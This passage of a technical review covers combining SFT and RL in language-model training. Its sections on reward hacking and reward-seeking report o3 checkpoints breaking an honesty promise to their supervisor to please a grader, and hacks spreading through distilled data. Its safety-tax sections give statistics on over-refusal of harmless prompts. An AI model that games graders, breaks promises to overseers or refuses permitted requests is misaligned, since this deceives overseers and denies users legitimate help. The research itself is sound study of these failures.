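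The argument also depends on the demonstrations being free of reward hacks. According to IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, exploits a model has learned can transfer to new tasks and spread to other models through distilled training data. Many developers collect demonstrations from a model already trained with RL and keep the ones that pass a checker. If that model hacked the same checker during its training, its hacks will pass the filter, and SFT or a joint method will then teach them directly.

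### How the starting point matters

Many RL recipes have no KL penalty. The SFT stage can then protect the model only by making hacks rare at the start, which delays them. In the two-answer example, let $h = 1-p$ be the probability of the hack and $\Delta$ its extra reward. Under plain policy-gradient training, the log-odds of the hack grow at a rate proportional to

$$h(1-h)\,\Delta.$$

A hack that starts in 1 per cent of responses takes about eight times as long to reach 50 per cent as one that starts in 10 per cent. GRPO reduces this ratio to just under four when groups are large, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages of rare successes.

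*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, illustrates a similar "rich-get-richer" pattern. Geodesic focuses on how a model's traits at the start of RL, including those from a first SFT stage, affect what RL amplifies.

In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin and colleagues report reward hacking when RL begins with little or no SFT. This is the experimental evidence that an SFT cold start protects against it. They note that their result differs from DeepSeek's experience with pure RL. They show only one example and do not identify the exploit.

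Partial credit is one possible explanation. The program that scores the card game checks first whether an answer is readable, then whether it uses the right numbers, and then whether it solves the problem. At checkpoint 10 of an SFT run, 80 per cent of the model's steps had an illegal format. By checkpoint 70, no steps had an illegal format, but 86 per cent still contained no valid solution. An RL reward that gives credit for readable answers could similarly rise much more than true success.

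A starting model that usually solves the task also has less to gain from hacking than one that rarely does, because its honest answers already earn a high average reward. This favours doing enough SFT before RL. Jin and colleagues did not test whether demonstrations during RL would have protected the weaker starting models as well.

### Pessimism's Paradox

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that more conservative offline training led to more reward hacking later, which seems to contradict the anchoring argument. They trained Qwen3-14B on preference pairs with DPO at three values of $\beta$, where a higher value keeps the model closer to its reference. They then ran RL against the average score of three small learned reward models and measured true accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

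Their measure of hacking is the gap

$$G(t) = \frac{r_{\text{proxy}}(t)}{|r_{\text{proxy}}(0)|+\varepsilon} - \frac{r_{\text{true}}(t)}{|r_{\text{true}}(0)|+\varepsilon},$$

where $t$ is the training step and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A positive gap means that the learned reward has grown by a larger factor than true accuracy. Total damage is the area under the positive parts of the curve. It was 31.1 at $\beta$ = 0.31, 43.0 at 1.00 and 145.8 at 2.38.

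These figures are weak evidence for a general rule. Three unrelated results would be in increasing order by chance one time in six, yet the paper reports the trend as significant at the 5 per cent level. A power law fits the three points exactly, but as Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge, this is guaranteed because it has three adjustable parameters.

The gap was also negative for most of training, which by their definition means that true accuracy had grown by the larger factor. It reached about −3 million in the least conservative run, probably because the first batch contained no correct answers. If $\varepsilon$ is 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, the usual value for the precision they name, dividing a later accuracy of 36 per cent by it gives 3 million. The damage measure counts negative gaps as zero, so the ranking may reflect the normalisation more than hacking.

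Sahoo and colleagues propose that conservative training lowers entropy, which leaves the model with fewer ways to improve without reward hacking. But entropy before RL was nearly the same in all three models, at 0.81 to 0.82, and it rose slightly during RL in the most conservative model. Their theorem states that entropy falls as $\beta$ rises, but their proof derives the opposite.

Even a sound result would apply only loosely to SFT. The first stage used preference pairs instead of demonstrations, and a higher $\beta$ also strengthened the penalty during RL, so the runs differed in both stages. There was no joint run for comparison.

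### How RL can teach a model to seek reward

A model may also learn a general tendency to seek reward, rather than one particular hack. Højmark and colleagues define this reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) uses examples to distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model seeks reward without hacking if it avoids hard-coding test results only because a grader might notice. A simple game-playing program that steers a boat in circles to collect points hacks without seeking reward, because it has no concept of reward. Demonstrations could therefore reduce hacking while leaving reward-seeking in place.

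Reward-seeking is difficult to observe because an honest model and a reward-seeking one behave the same way whenever the grader rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing what a model believes:

1. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents describing a world in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
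2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how much more often each behaviour occurred when the grader was said to prefer it.

The second authority is needed because a model told only that the grader likes a certain coding style might infer that users like it too. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each model had been trained to please.

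They then applied it to checkpoints from an o3 training run that had no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, but it could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
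| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints also followed the grader's preferred style more strongly on average. Results changed comparatively little in contests between other authorities, so the increase was not just a greater tendency to believe the documents. The trend varied between evaluations, and the promise test compares only two checkpoints. In a separate experiment, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version trained to hack rewards shifted by 86 points.

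Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found something similar after training gpt-oss-120b and another open model, Kimi K2.5, on varied coding tasks with loopholes. Both models learned to hack and also did so in unfamiliar environments with a different structure. They sought reward more often than before training.

But RL with a checker does not always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the belief experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. It did not find the increase seen in o3. The amount and variety of RL may explain the difference, but neither experiment tested this.

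Højmark and colleagues expect further RL to encourage reward-seeking, because following the grader's preferences earns high scores in many environments. Such arguments have mostly been qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can compare and test these arguments quantitatively.

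The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. With enough variety in the training tasks, reward-seeking becomes dominant even when it is initially very rare. Each tenfold reduction in its starting probability increases the variety required by a roughly constant factor. If real models behave this way, an SFT stage that makes reward-seeking rare will protect less as developers make their RL more varied.

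Using demonstrations during RL would raise a related problem, because the SFT loss does not distinguish an honest model from a reward-seeking one that expects the grader to check for honesty. Both can reproduce an honest demonstration equally well. Højmark and colleagues argue similarly that RL itself has nothing to penalise in a model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences.

### The missing comparison

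None of the studies cited here compares joint and sequential training against the same flawed checker while measuring true success separately. The closest test of a joint method is BRIDGE's experiment with randomly reversed rewards, which had no sequential run and no consistent flaw for the model to exploit.

The access-control task from Arunkumar and colleagues would suit such a test, because a program can compute the true score exactly. Both approaches would need to be run with the same demonstrations and at several anchor strengths. Their true scores would need to be compared at equal checker scores, since otherwise a method could appear resistant to hacking just because it had learned less. The test should also include RL prompts without demonstrations, where a KL penalty still applies but the joint method has no direct anchor.

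## The alignment tax in reasoning models, 2025 and 2026

The alignment tax returned in 2025, when researchers began adding safety training to models that had already learned to reason at length. InstructGPT's developers had reduced the tax by mixing pretraining text into RL, but the early safety recipes for reasoning models used a separate stage with no such protection. Researchers call the resulting loss of reasoning ability the safety tax. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR$^2$*, measure it as the drop in a model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks, and count it as zero if the score rises. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the loss as inevitable, but in several later experiments the tax was close to zero.

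Over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests, is different from a loss of reasoning ability. A model may refuse to explain how to kill a computer process yet still be able to solve every mathematics problem. Because benchmarks count a refused problem as a wrong answer, over-refusal can look like a loss of ability.

### Safety training after reasoning training

Huang, Hu and colleagues (*Safety Tax*, 2025) studied three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models built from the same Qwen chat model. They ran five passes of SFT on 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers from one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every answer contains the same short thought followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote long reasoning before each answer.

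The table shows the results for one of the models, s1.1-32B. The last column is the percentage of 1,000 new harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
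| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Safety training on DirectRefusal reduced the rate of harmful answers by 59.6 points but lowered the reasoning score from 63.40 to 32.49, a tax of 30.91 points. Reasoning training had added only 22.6 points, so the model ended up worse at reasoning than before that training. The short thought in every DirectRefusal example probably taught it to stop thinking early. Reasoning training had itself made the model much less safe.

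SafeChain improved safety little or not at all on the other two models. It lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by just 1.0 point, but harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. On the third model, LIMO, the GPQA score fell by 8.1 points and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent. Huang and colleagues guessed that the DeepSeek model's score fell little because a related model had written SafeChain's answers.

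All three models had learned to reason through SFT, so the experiment shows interference between two SFT stages and does not test SFT followed by RL.

### Safety answers in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, developed the guess into a method. Before its safety training, the model rewrites the reasoning and answer in each training example in its own words. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it, a filter rejects it and restores the original text. The model is then trained on the resulting examples with ordinary SFT.

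The method was tested on s1.1-7B, which initially averaged 57.8 per cent on four reasoning benchmarks and gave safe answers to 38.3 per cent of harmful prompts.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten data | Safe answers, original data | Safe answers, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
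| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |

Rewriting reduced the tax from 39.3 to 9.1 points for DirectRefusal, but only from 17.1 to 13.7 for STAR-1, whose examples already contain detailed reasoning. Some of DirectRefusal's improvement may therefore come from replacing one fixed thought with longer and more varied ones rather than from matching the model's style.

Xie and colleagues also compared each trained model's mathematics solutions with the original model's. As they added more DirectRefusal examples, the solutions became both less similar to the original model's and less accurate. This is weak evidence about the cause, because any damage to a model would change its solutions. Varying the data directly is more informative, and rewriting all of the 600 training examples instead of none increased accuracy from 29.0 to 66.4 per cent.

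In another run they trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA) on the rewritten DirectRefusal data, at a fifth of the usual learning rate. The model then gave safe answers to 98.7 per cent of harmful prompts and averaged 59.2 on reasoning, with no alignment tax. The same procedure with the original data left the rate of safe answers unchanged at 38.3 per cent, which suggests that the model learned almost nothing from that data.

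Over-refusal was severe even after very little safety training. Before that training, s1.1-7B answered every question in XSTest, a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous. After SFT on the original DirectRefusal or STAR-1 data, it answered about half. Training on ten examples from any of the datasets raised safe answers to between 88 and 98 per cent, but the model then answered only 30 to 52 per cent of the harmless questions. With all 959 examples from R1-ACT, which include harmless requests, it answered 81 per cent.

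### Removing conflicting gradients

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* attributes part of the tax to gradients, because a step that improves safety may move weights that other abilities depend on. Its method computes gradients on a small set of general examples and removes their directions from the safety gradient $g$:

$$\tilde g = g - U\left(U^\top g\right).$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the general gradients. Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient of its loss on general text is (2, 0), and the safety gradient is (−3, 4). An ordinary step with a learning rate of 0.01 changes the weights by (0.03, −0.04) and raises the general loss by about 2 × 0.03 = 0.06.

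Here $U$ is the single vector (1, 0), and the projected gradient is (−3, 4) − (−3, 0) = (0, 4). The step becomes (0, −0.04), which leaves the general loss unchanged to a first approximation. The safety loss still falls by about 0.16, compared with 0.25 without the projection. The projection protects only abilities that the general examples represent, and only when the steps are small.

The experiments used ordinary chat models, not reasoning models. Each model was trained on 10,000 safety examples, and the general gradients came from 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B after SFT followed by DPO. The first two columns measure resistance to disguised harmful requests and refusals of toxic messages from real users.

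| Training | Resists disguised requests | Refuses toxic messages | IFEval | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 56.6 | 15.8 | 67.3 | 1.9 |
| SFT then DPO | 99.9 | 59.4 | 43.3 | 0.3 |
| With 10,000 general examples added | 75.7 | 17.6 | 59.2 | 4.1 |
| With projection | 94.5 | 45.8 | 57.7 | 3.3 |

Projection recovered 14 of the 24 points lost on instruction following (IFEval), but reduced safety somewhat. On Qwen2.5-7B, it recovered nearly all of the instruction-following loss. Adding general examples preserved instruction following about as well on Llama, but lost most of the safety gain on toxic messages. SFT with these examples took 4 hours 5 minutes, compared with 2 hours 56 minutes with projection and 1 hour 49 minutes for plain SFT.

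The paper's summary figure, the average percentage change on ten benchmarks, is less reliable. Projection raises it from 19.74% to 32.98% for Llama and from 33.98% to 42.74% for Qwen. But Llama's starting score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, is so low that a three-point difference in score adds 15.8 percentage points to the average, more than the whole improvement. Without SimpleQA, Llama would have a higher average when trained without projection.

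### SFT and RL on the same safety prompts

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared SFT on the answers in the STAR-1 safety dataset with RL on the same prompts, where a learned reward model scored the model's own answers. It also tested SFT on two other safety datasets. The RL used no mathematics problems. The safety columns show the share of risky requests refused on AIR-Bench, and the reasoning columns show average scores on GPQA, MATH-500 and two years of AIME.

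| Training | Safety, DeepSeek-distilled 7B | Reasoning, DeepSeek-distilled 7B | Safety, Qwen3-8B | Reasoning, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 54.5 | 40 | 67.7 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 41 | 50.6 | 43 | 59.9 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 25 | 52.7 | 29 | 64.7 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 59 | 54.5 | 51 | 68.1 |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 66 | 55.9 | 58 | 68.5 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that SFT degrades reasoning and RL preserves it. Their averages support a narrower claim, since SFT on STAR-1 did not lower the reasoning average. The choice of demonstrations changed that average by up to 8.2 points, while replacing STAR-1 SFT with RL changed it by 1.4 points on one model and 0.4 on the other. RL had a clearer advantage in safety, although a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on AIR-Bench.

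Fine-tuning on STAR-1 had lowered the score of Xie and colleagues' model by 17.1 points. One likely reason for the difference is that Xie and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, used a learning rate ten times higher than Jia and colleagues used for SFT. The models and tests also differed, so this comparison cannot show that the learning rate was responsible, but some of the largest reported taxes may come from unnecessarily high learning rates.

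RL does not always avoid the tax either. Sun and colleagues ran GRPO on the same DeepSeek-distilled model with a single reward for safe responses. The model's average on five ability tests fell from 65.5 to 61.8, almost as low as the 61.5 it scored after SFT on STAR-1. Most of the loss was in programming and general knowledge, which Jia and colleagues did not test. *RL's Razor* found that RL usually changes a model less than SFT does, but a reward based only on safety does not directly penalize the loss of other skills.

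### Training safety and mathematics together

RECAP, which researchers at Meta first released in October 2025, trains a model on several goals in one RL stage. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. For half of the safety prompts, the model must continue from up to 500 words of flawed reasoning. An unsafe model wrote this reasoning for the harmful prompts, and an overcautious model wrote it for the harmless ones. The model being trained earns a high reward only if it departs from the flawed reasoning, and training skips the tokens of that reasoning.

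The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. The second column shows results for the same harmful prompts with an unsafe opening.

| Training | Safe answers | Safe after an unsafe opening | Helpful on XSTest | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 45.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 | 70.0 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 77.0 | 59.4 | 78.4 | 81.8 | 66.7 |
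| SFT on the mixed data | 73.5 | 57.5 | 80.0 | 81.9 | 63.3 |
| RL on the mixed data | 96.8 | 79.2 | 78.0 | 82.2 | 66.7 |
| RECAP | 99.7 | 98.7 | 91.9 | 83.6 | 70.0 |

The alignment tax on mathematics was small, so there was little to remove. AIME scores differed by at most two problems out of 30, and even SFT on safety data alone preserved the MATH-500 score. The methods differed mainly in refusals. Ordinary RL on the mixed data made the model safer but less helpful on harmless questions, while RECAP avoided this loss of helpfulness. On a 14-billion-parameter model, ordinary RL and RECAP had the same XSTest score, so flawed openings are not always necessary to prevent over-refusal.

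Safe openings gave worse results than none, because the model could earn the reward by continuing them without learning to correct itself. When every harmful prompt had a flawed opening, the model did not learn to begin safe reasoning on its own. A similar failure had occurred with Prefix-RFT when all eight answers in a group began with a demonstration.

Sun and colleagues' method, SAVeR², keeps a short SFT stage, which uses 100 examples to train the model to assess a request before answering. It then applies GRPO to a mix of harmful prompts and mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems. For harmful prompts, the reward is the sum of four scores, for assessing the risk, avoiding harmful content, keeping the reasoning and answer consistent, and offering useful alternatives. Sun and colleagues call these rewards verifiable, but GPT-4o assigns them, so their weaknesses are closer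 to those of learned rewards than to those of an answer checker.

SAVeR² changes the safety gradient $g_s$ only when it conflicts with the reasoning gradient $g_r$:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min\left(0,\; g_s\cdot g_r\right)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r.$$

With $g_r$ = (2, 0), a safety gradient of (−3, 4) again becomes (0, 4). A safety gradient of (3, 4) would improve both goals, so SAVeR² leaves it unchanged. The earlier projection would reduce it to (0, 4) as well.

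Average ability changed by +1.5, −0.7 and +0.5 points on DeepSeek-distilled models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, respectively. The 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8. Sun and colleagues also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Its score for safe reasoning rose from 38.0 to 73.0, while its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

The claim that the method eliminates the tax is too strong. With the method, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench still fell from 39.8 to 33.7 per cent. It fell to 30.1 per cent without the reasoning data and to 32.5 per cent without projection. The scores are consistent with a test of 166 problems, so projection preserved about two correct answers and the reasoning data about six.

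Over-refusal was a much larger problem. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7 per cent of harmless prompts. SAVeR² raised this to 47.7 per cent, or to 22.3 per cent when training included harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The safety scores in the main comparison match those of the version trained without such prompts, so they came from the model that refused nearly half of the harmless prompts.

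### On-policy answers, mixed tasks or merged stages

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to isolating the effect of on-policy data. It used prompts from the same source for three kinds of training. Two of them were SFT, one on an outside model's answers and the other on safe answers that the model itself had written before training.

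In the third, OPSA, the model writes new answers throughout training. A frozen copy of the model receives the same request plus an instruction to refuse harmful requests or help with harmless ones. Training moves the model's next-token probabilities towards the copy's. The table shows averages over five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training answers | Harmful responses (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Reasoning and code (%) |
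|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 0.7 | 68.3 |
| Outside model's, fixed | 41.3 | 1.6 | 63.8 |
| The model's own, fixed | 17.2 | 9.9 | 64.8 |
| The model's own, fresh | 12.5 | 7.0 | 67.9 |

Fresh answers reduced the average tax to 0.4 points, from 3.5 with fixed answers. Some of that reduction may come from the different loss, which also keeps the model close to its frozen copy on harmless prompts. The copy's guidance differs most from the original model's behaviour in the first ten tokens of a response, where the model begins to comply or refuse. A correction concentrated there is less likely to disturb a long calculation. Although the tax on ability nearly disappeared, the model refused ten times as many harmless prompts as before.

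Fixed answers can still be a reasonable choice. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which introduced the method in the third row, reports that on a 0.6-billion-parameter model the method gave better safety than GRPO and approached on-policy self-distillation in much less time.

The evidence for mixing in other tasks is weaker. Adding reasoning problems preserved a few points in SAVeR², but Peng and colleagues' SFT runs maintained the MATH-500 score with or without them. Harmless prompts had a clearer benefit in SAVeR², where they more than halved over-refusal. Mixing is not always necessary, since Jia and colleagues' RL maintained reasoning scores without any mathematics in the mix.

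None of these experiments merges SFT and RL into one stage. RECAP mixes several tasks within RL, but the model is not trained to imitate its flawed openings as demonstrations. SAVeR² finishes SFT before starting an RL stage that covers several tasks. A developer can therefore use on-policy answers, reasoning problems and harmless prompts to reduce the alignment tax of safety training while keeping SFT and RL separate.

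## One loss for every stage, and what large training runs do, late 2026

In October 2026, Song and colleagues published experiments on their method, which uses the SFT loss at every stage. They trained models from scratch, including pretraining, so their experiments tested a broader claim than those on earlier joint methods.

### From reward to likelihood

Let $p_\theta(x)$ be the probability that the model answers question $x$ correctly. With right-or-wrong rewards,

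$$p_\theta(x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y).$$

Plain RL raises the average of $p_\theta$ over questions. Song and colleagues use Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning (MaxRL), an algorithm that several of them had helped to develop, which raises the average of its logarithm. The gradient of $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_\theta$ times the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta$, so

$$\nabla\log p_\theta(x) = \frac{\nabla p_\theta(x)}{p_\theta(x)} = \sum_y \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)}{p_\theta(x)}\;\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

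The fraction on the right is the model's distribution with the wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. The update is therefore the same as an SFT update that uses the model's current correct answers as demonstrations.

The trainer estimates $p$ from a group of rollouts and weights each correct one by $1/p$. If 2 rollouts in 8 are correct, the estimate is 0.25, so each correct rollout gets a weight of 4 and the other six get zero. Averaged over the group, each correct rollout contributes 4/8, or one half, as it would in SFT on two demonstrations.

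MaxRL's weights in a group of 8 rollouts add up to 8 whenever at least one rollout is correct, so a question the model solved once counts as much as one it solved every time. In plain RL, every correct rollout has a weight of 1, so the question solved once would count one-eighth as much. With MaxRL, the model still learns nothing from a question when every rollout fails.

Static data, meaning text fixed before training, now fits into the same loss:

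$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_s \lambda_s(t)\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q_s}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

Each source $s$, such as web text, demonstrations or correct rollouts, has a distribution $q_s$ and a share $\lambda_s(t)$ of the mixture at step $t$. Staged training switches the shares between 0 and 1, while unified training can use several sources at the same step.

Static text can carry more weight in training than its share of tokens. Suppose it makes up 5 per cent of a batch and all answers are equally long. If every question has a correct rollout, the static text carries 5 per cent of the total weight. If half the questions have none, their rollouts carry no weight and the static text's share rises to 9.5 per cent. A weaker model therefore imitates more, without the explicit switch that HPT and ReLIFT use.

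Song and colleagues also compared their shared loss with a sum of two separately averaged losses, as in InstructGPT's PPO-ptx. The shared loss scored highest on two of three tests, but it did not consistently score higher when both versions used the same starting model and data. Any benefit of unified training therefore seems to come mainly from mixing the data, and less from the shared loss.

### Learning puzzles from scratch

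The first experiments used a model with 124 million parameters, small enough to train many times. It learned from 20 billion tokens of general text and 510 million tokens of worked solutions to logic puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives on each floor of a tower. The solutions included clues about a named person's best friend and about the person on the highest floor. RL introduced combinations of these, such as the best friend of the person on the highest floor.

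Staged runs trained on the general text, then made one, two or four passes over the solutions, and then trained with MaxRL. Unified runs mixed the solutions into the last fifth of pretraining and added 4 to 64 solutions to each RL batch of 512 rollouts. The table shows four models before RL. The loss is on general text the models had not seen, and lower is better.

| Training before RL | Familiar clues solved (%) | New combinations solved (%) | Larger puzzles solved in 16 attempts (%) | General benchmarks (%) | Loss on general text |
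|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.4 | 2.54 |
| Unified, most solutions | 52.0 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 42.0 | 2.54 |
| Staged, best after RL | 87.0 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 35.1 | 12.36 |
| Staged, least forgetting | 65.2 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 38.5 | 4.14 |

A developer choosing by accuracy at this point would have picked a staged model. But after RL, the best unified runs were more accurate than the best staged run, which solved 24.5 per cent of the puzzles with 8 or 9 people and 16.9 per cent of those with 10 or 11. Unified training also did better on puzzles with 12 people, a size that appeared in neither the solutions nor RL.

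Staged training was also more sensitive to repetition than unified training. At the higher learning rate, increasing the number of passes through the solutions from two to four lowered its final accuracy on the smaller puzzles from 24.5 to 15.2 per cent. Pretraining in two of the best unified runs included about two and four passes' worth of solutions.

The comparison is closer when compute is taken into account. For puzzle sizes that RL had covered, staged training did best at intermediate budgets, and unified training did best at the smallest and largest. On the 12-person puzzles, unified training led at almost every budget. The search over settings also favoured unified training, because the researchers tried 25 mixtures of solutions before and during RL but only six staged settings, and the best of 25 noisy results tends to look better than the best of six.

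The difference in forgetting is too large to be due to chance. The staged model that did best after RL had a loss of 12.36 on general text, worse than the 10.8 it would get by giving equal probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Its scores on most of the general benchmarks were close to random guessing. A small model trained on only one kind of puzzle is an extreme case, so the benefit of mixing would probably be smaller with more varied demonstrations.

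Mixing a little general text into RL, too, lowered the loss on such text from 2.57–2.62 to about 2.54. General benchmark scores rose in seven of eight settings, by less than 0.7 points each time, but puzzle accuracy fell in most comparisons.

### Static text during mathematical RL

A second set of experiments is closer to ordinary practice. The researchers pretrained a 0.76-billion-parameter model on 372 billion tokens and then ran RL on about 12,000 mathematics problems. During RL they mixed in 0 to 5 per cent static text from a 240-million-token collection of web pages, mathematics, code and reasoning traces. The staged run instead trained on this collection before RL.

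The table shows the loss on unseen text of the same kinds as the collection, relative to the model before RL. SciQ tests school-level science.

| Training | Change in loss | Mathematics (%) | Coding (%) | MMLU (%) | SciQ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0 | 12.2 | 16.5 | 37.0 | 51.0 |
| Static text, then RL | +0.047 | 24.2 | 20.6 | 37.5 | 53.0 |
| RL only | +0.074 | 24.8 | 20.3 | 37.1 | 50.2 |
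| RL with 0.5% static text | −0.087 | 24.3 | 16.5 | 40.0 | 62.0 |
| RL with 2% | −0.127 | 24.0 | 15.4 | 40.7 | 67.0 |
| RL with 5% | −0.147 | 23.9 | 15.9 | 40.8 | 65.1 |

The mixture barely changed mathematics accuracy but improved the loss and the scores on both knowledge tests. Some of this improvement is new learning rather than retention, because the scores rose above those of the model before RL, which was still small enough to benefit from more general text.

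By contrast, mixing in static text removed the gain of almost four points in coding accuracy that mathematical RL alone had produced. With 2 or 5 per cent static text, accuracy ended slightly below its level before RL. The mixed models still solved at least as many coding problems in 32 attempts as the RL-only model, so they were less reliable at coding but could still reach correct programs.

The code in the static text did not protect coding accuracy. With a constant 0.5 per cent mixture, removing the main code sources raised accuracy from 16.5 to 18.7 per cent, and replacing them with tested Python answers left it unchanged.

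Changing when the static text appeared helped more consistently. The researchers compared four schedules that all averaged 0.5 per cent static text. The one that started at 2 per cent and fell to zero by the middle of training reached 18.9 per cent on coding, compared with 16.5 for the constant mixture, and scored slightly higher on SciQ. It kept less of the improvement in loss, at −0.063 instead of −0.087. Mathematics accuracy stayed between 24.0 and 24.8 per cent under all four schedules.

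Song and colleagues also tested a KL penalty as an alternative to the mixtures, using three strengths and the model before RL as the reference. A stronger penalty limited the rise in loss, but the strongest also lowered mathematics accuracy substantially. None matched the mixtures' combination of mathematics accuracy, lower loss and higher MMLU and SciQ scores, although the weaker penalties gave better coding accuracy. The comparison is slightly unequal, because a KL penalty can only hold a model near its starting point, whereas training on more text can teach it something new.

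The choice of RL objective also affected the results. With 2 per cent static text, plain RL scored 71.7 per cent on SciQ and MaxRL scored 67.0 per cent, while MaxRL solved more mathematics problems within 32 attempts. This may be partly because plain RL, unlike MaxRL, does not multiply correct rollouts by $1/p$, so the same amount of static text has more influence on the update.

### Learning code afterwards

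Song and colleagues then measured plasticity by training the staged model and four unified models with the same RL on 20,000 Python problems, without any static text. The table shows accuracy on two coding tests after 4,000 updates and, for the second test, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Earlier mathematical training | HumanEval+ (%) | MBPP+ (%) | MBPP+, 16 attempts (%) |
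|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | 22.9 | 29.8 | 52.1 |
| Unified, 0.5% | 23.7 | 30.3 | 52.9 |
| Unified, 2% | 24.1 | 31.8 | 56.9 |
| Unified, 5% | 25.0 | 32.7 | 58.5 |

The unified models started with lower coding accuracy than the staged model but finished ahead, so they had a greater capacity to learn despite scoring lower after the mathematics stage. In a separate test with questions about physics, history, business and other subjects, two unified models again started behind the staged model and finished with higher accuracy.

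The coding comparison leaves out the model trained only with RL, so it cannot show how much of the advantage came from the static text. Unified training also used a different RL system, in which rollouts came from copies of the model that were typically 12 to 44 updates behind.

### Why the sequential results still stand

These findings are compatible with those of Limozin and colleagues, who found that SFT followed by RL gave higher accuracy in mathematics than several joint methods. The demonstrations in their study were expert answers to the problems used in RL. The static text in the 0.76-billion-parameter experiments came mostly from a general corpus, and it did not make the model better at mathematics. It improved the model's knowledge, loss and later learning, but Limozin and colleagues did not test any of these.

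The puzzle experiments used expert solutions, but only to puzzles without the clue combinations that RL introduced. The unified models also learned most of what they could from those solutions before RL began. With the largest mixture, they made about four passes over the solutions during pretraining and at most one more during RL. Like the corrected sequential pipeline, unified training used demonstrations before RL, but it kept general text in the mix. *Sequential Beats Joint* examined a different choice, how to combine RL with a teacher's scores.

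A developer could therefore add general text to both SFT and RL and still run them one after the other. How much to add is unknown. Song and colleagues found no mixture or schedule that was best on every measure, and they offer no scaling law to predict one for a larger model. Most of their runs trained on one RL task at a time, while commercial models train on many. A model may improve at different speeds on different tasks, and the tasks may require conflicting changes to the same weights.

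### The order of stages in three 2026 models

Three technical reports from 2026 show developers keeping SFT and RL separate while mixing demonstration-like data into earlier training.

| Model | Parameters, total (active per token) | Main stages of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
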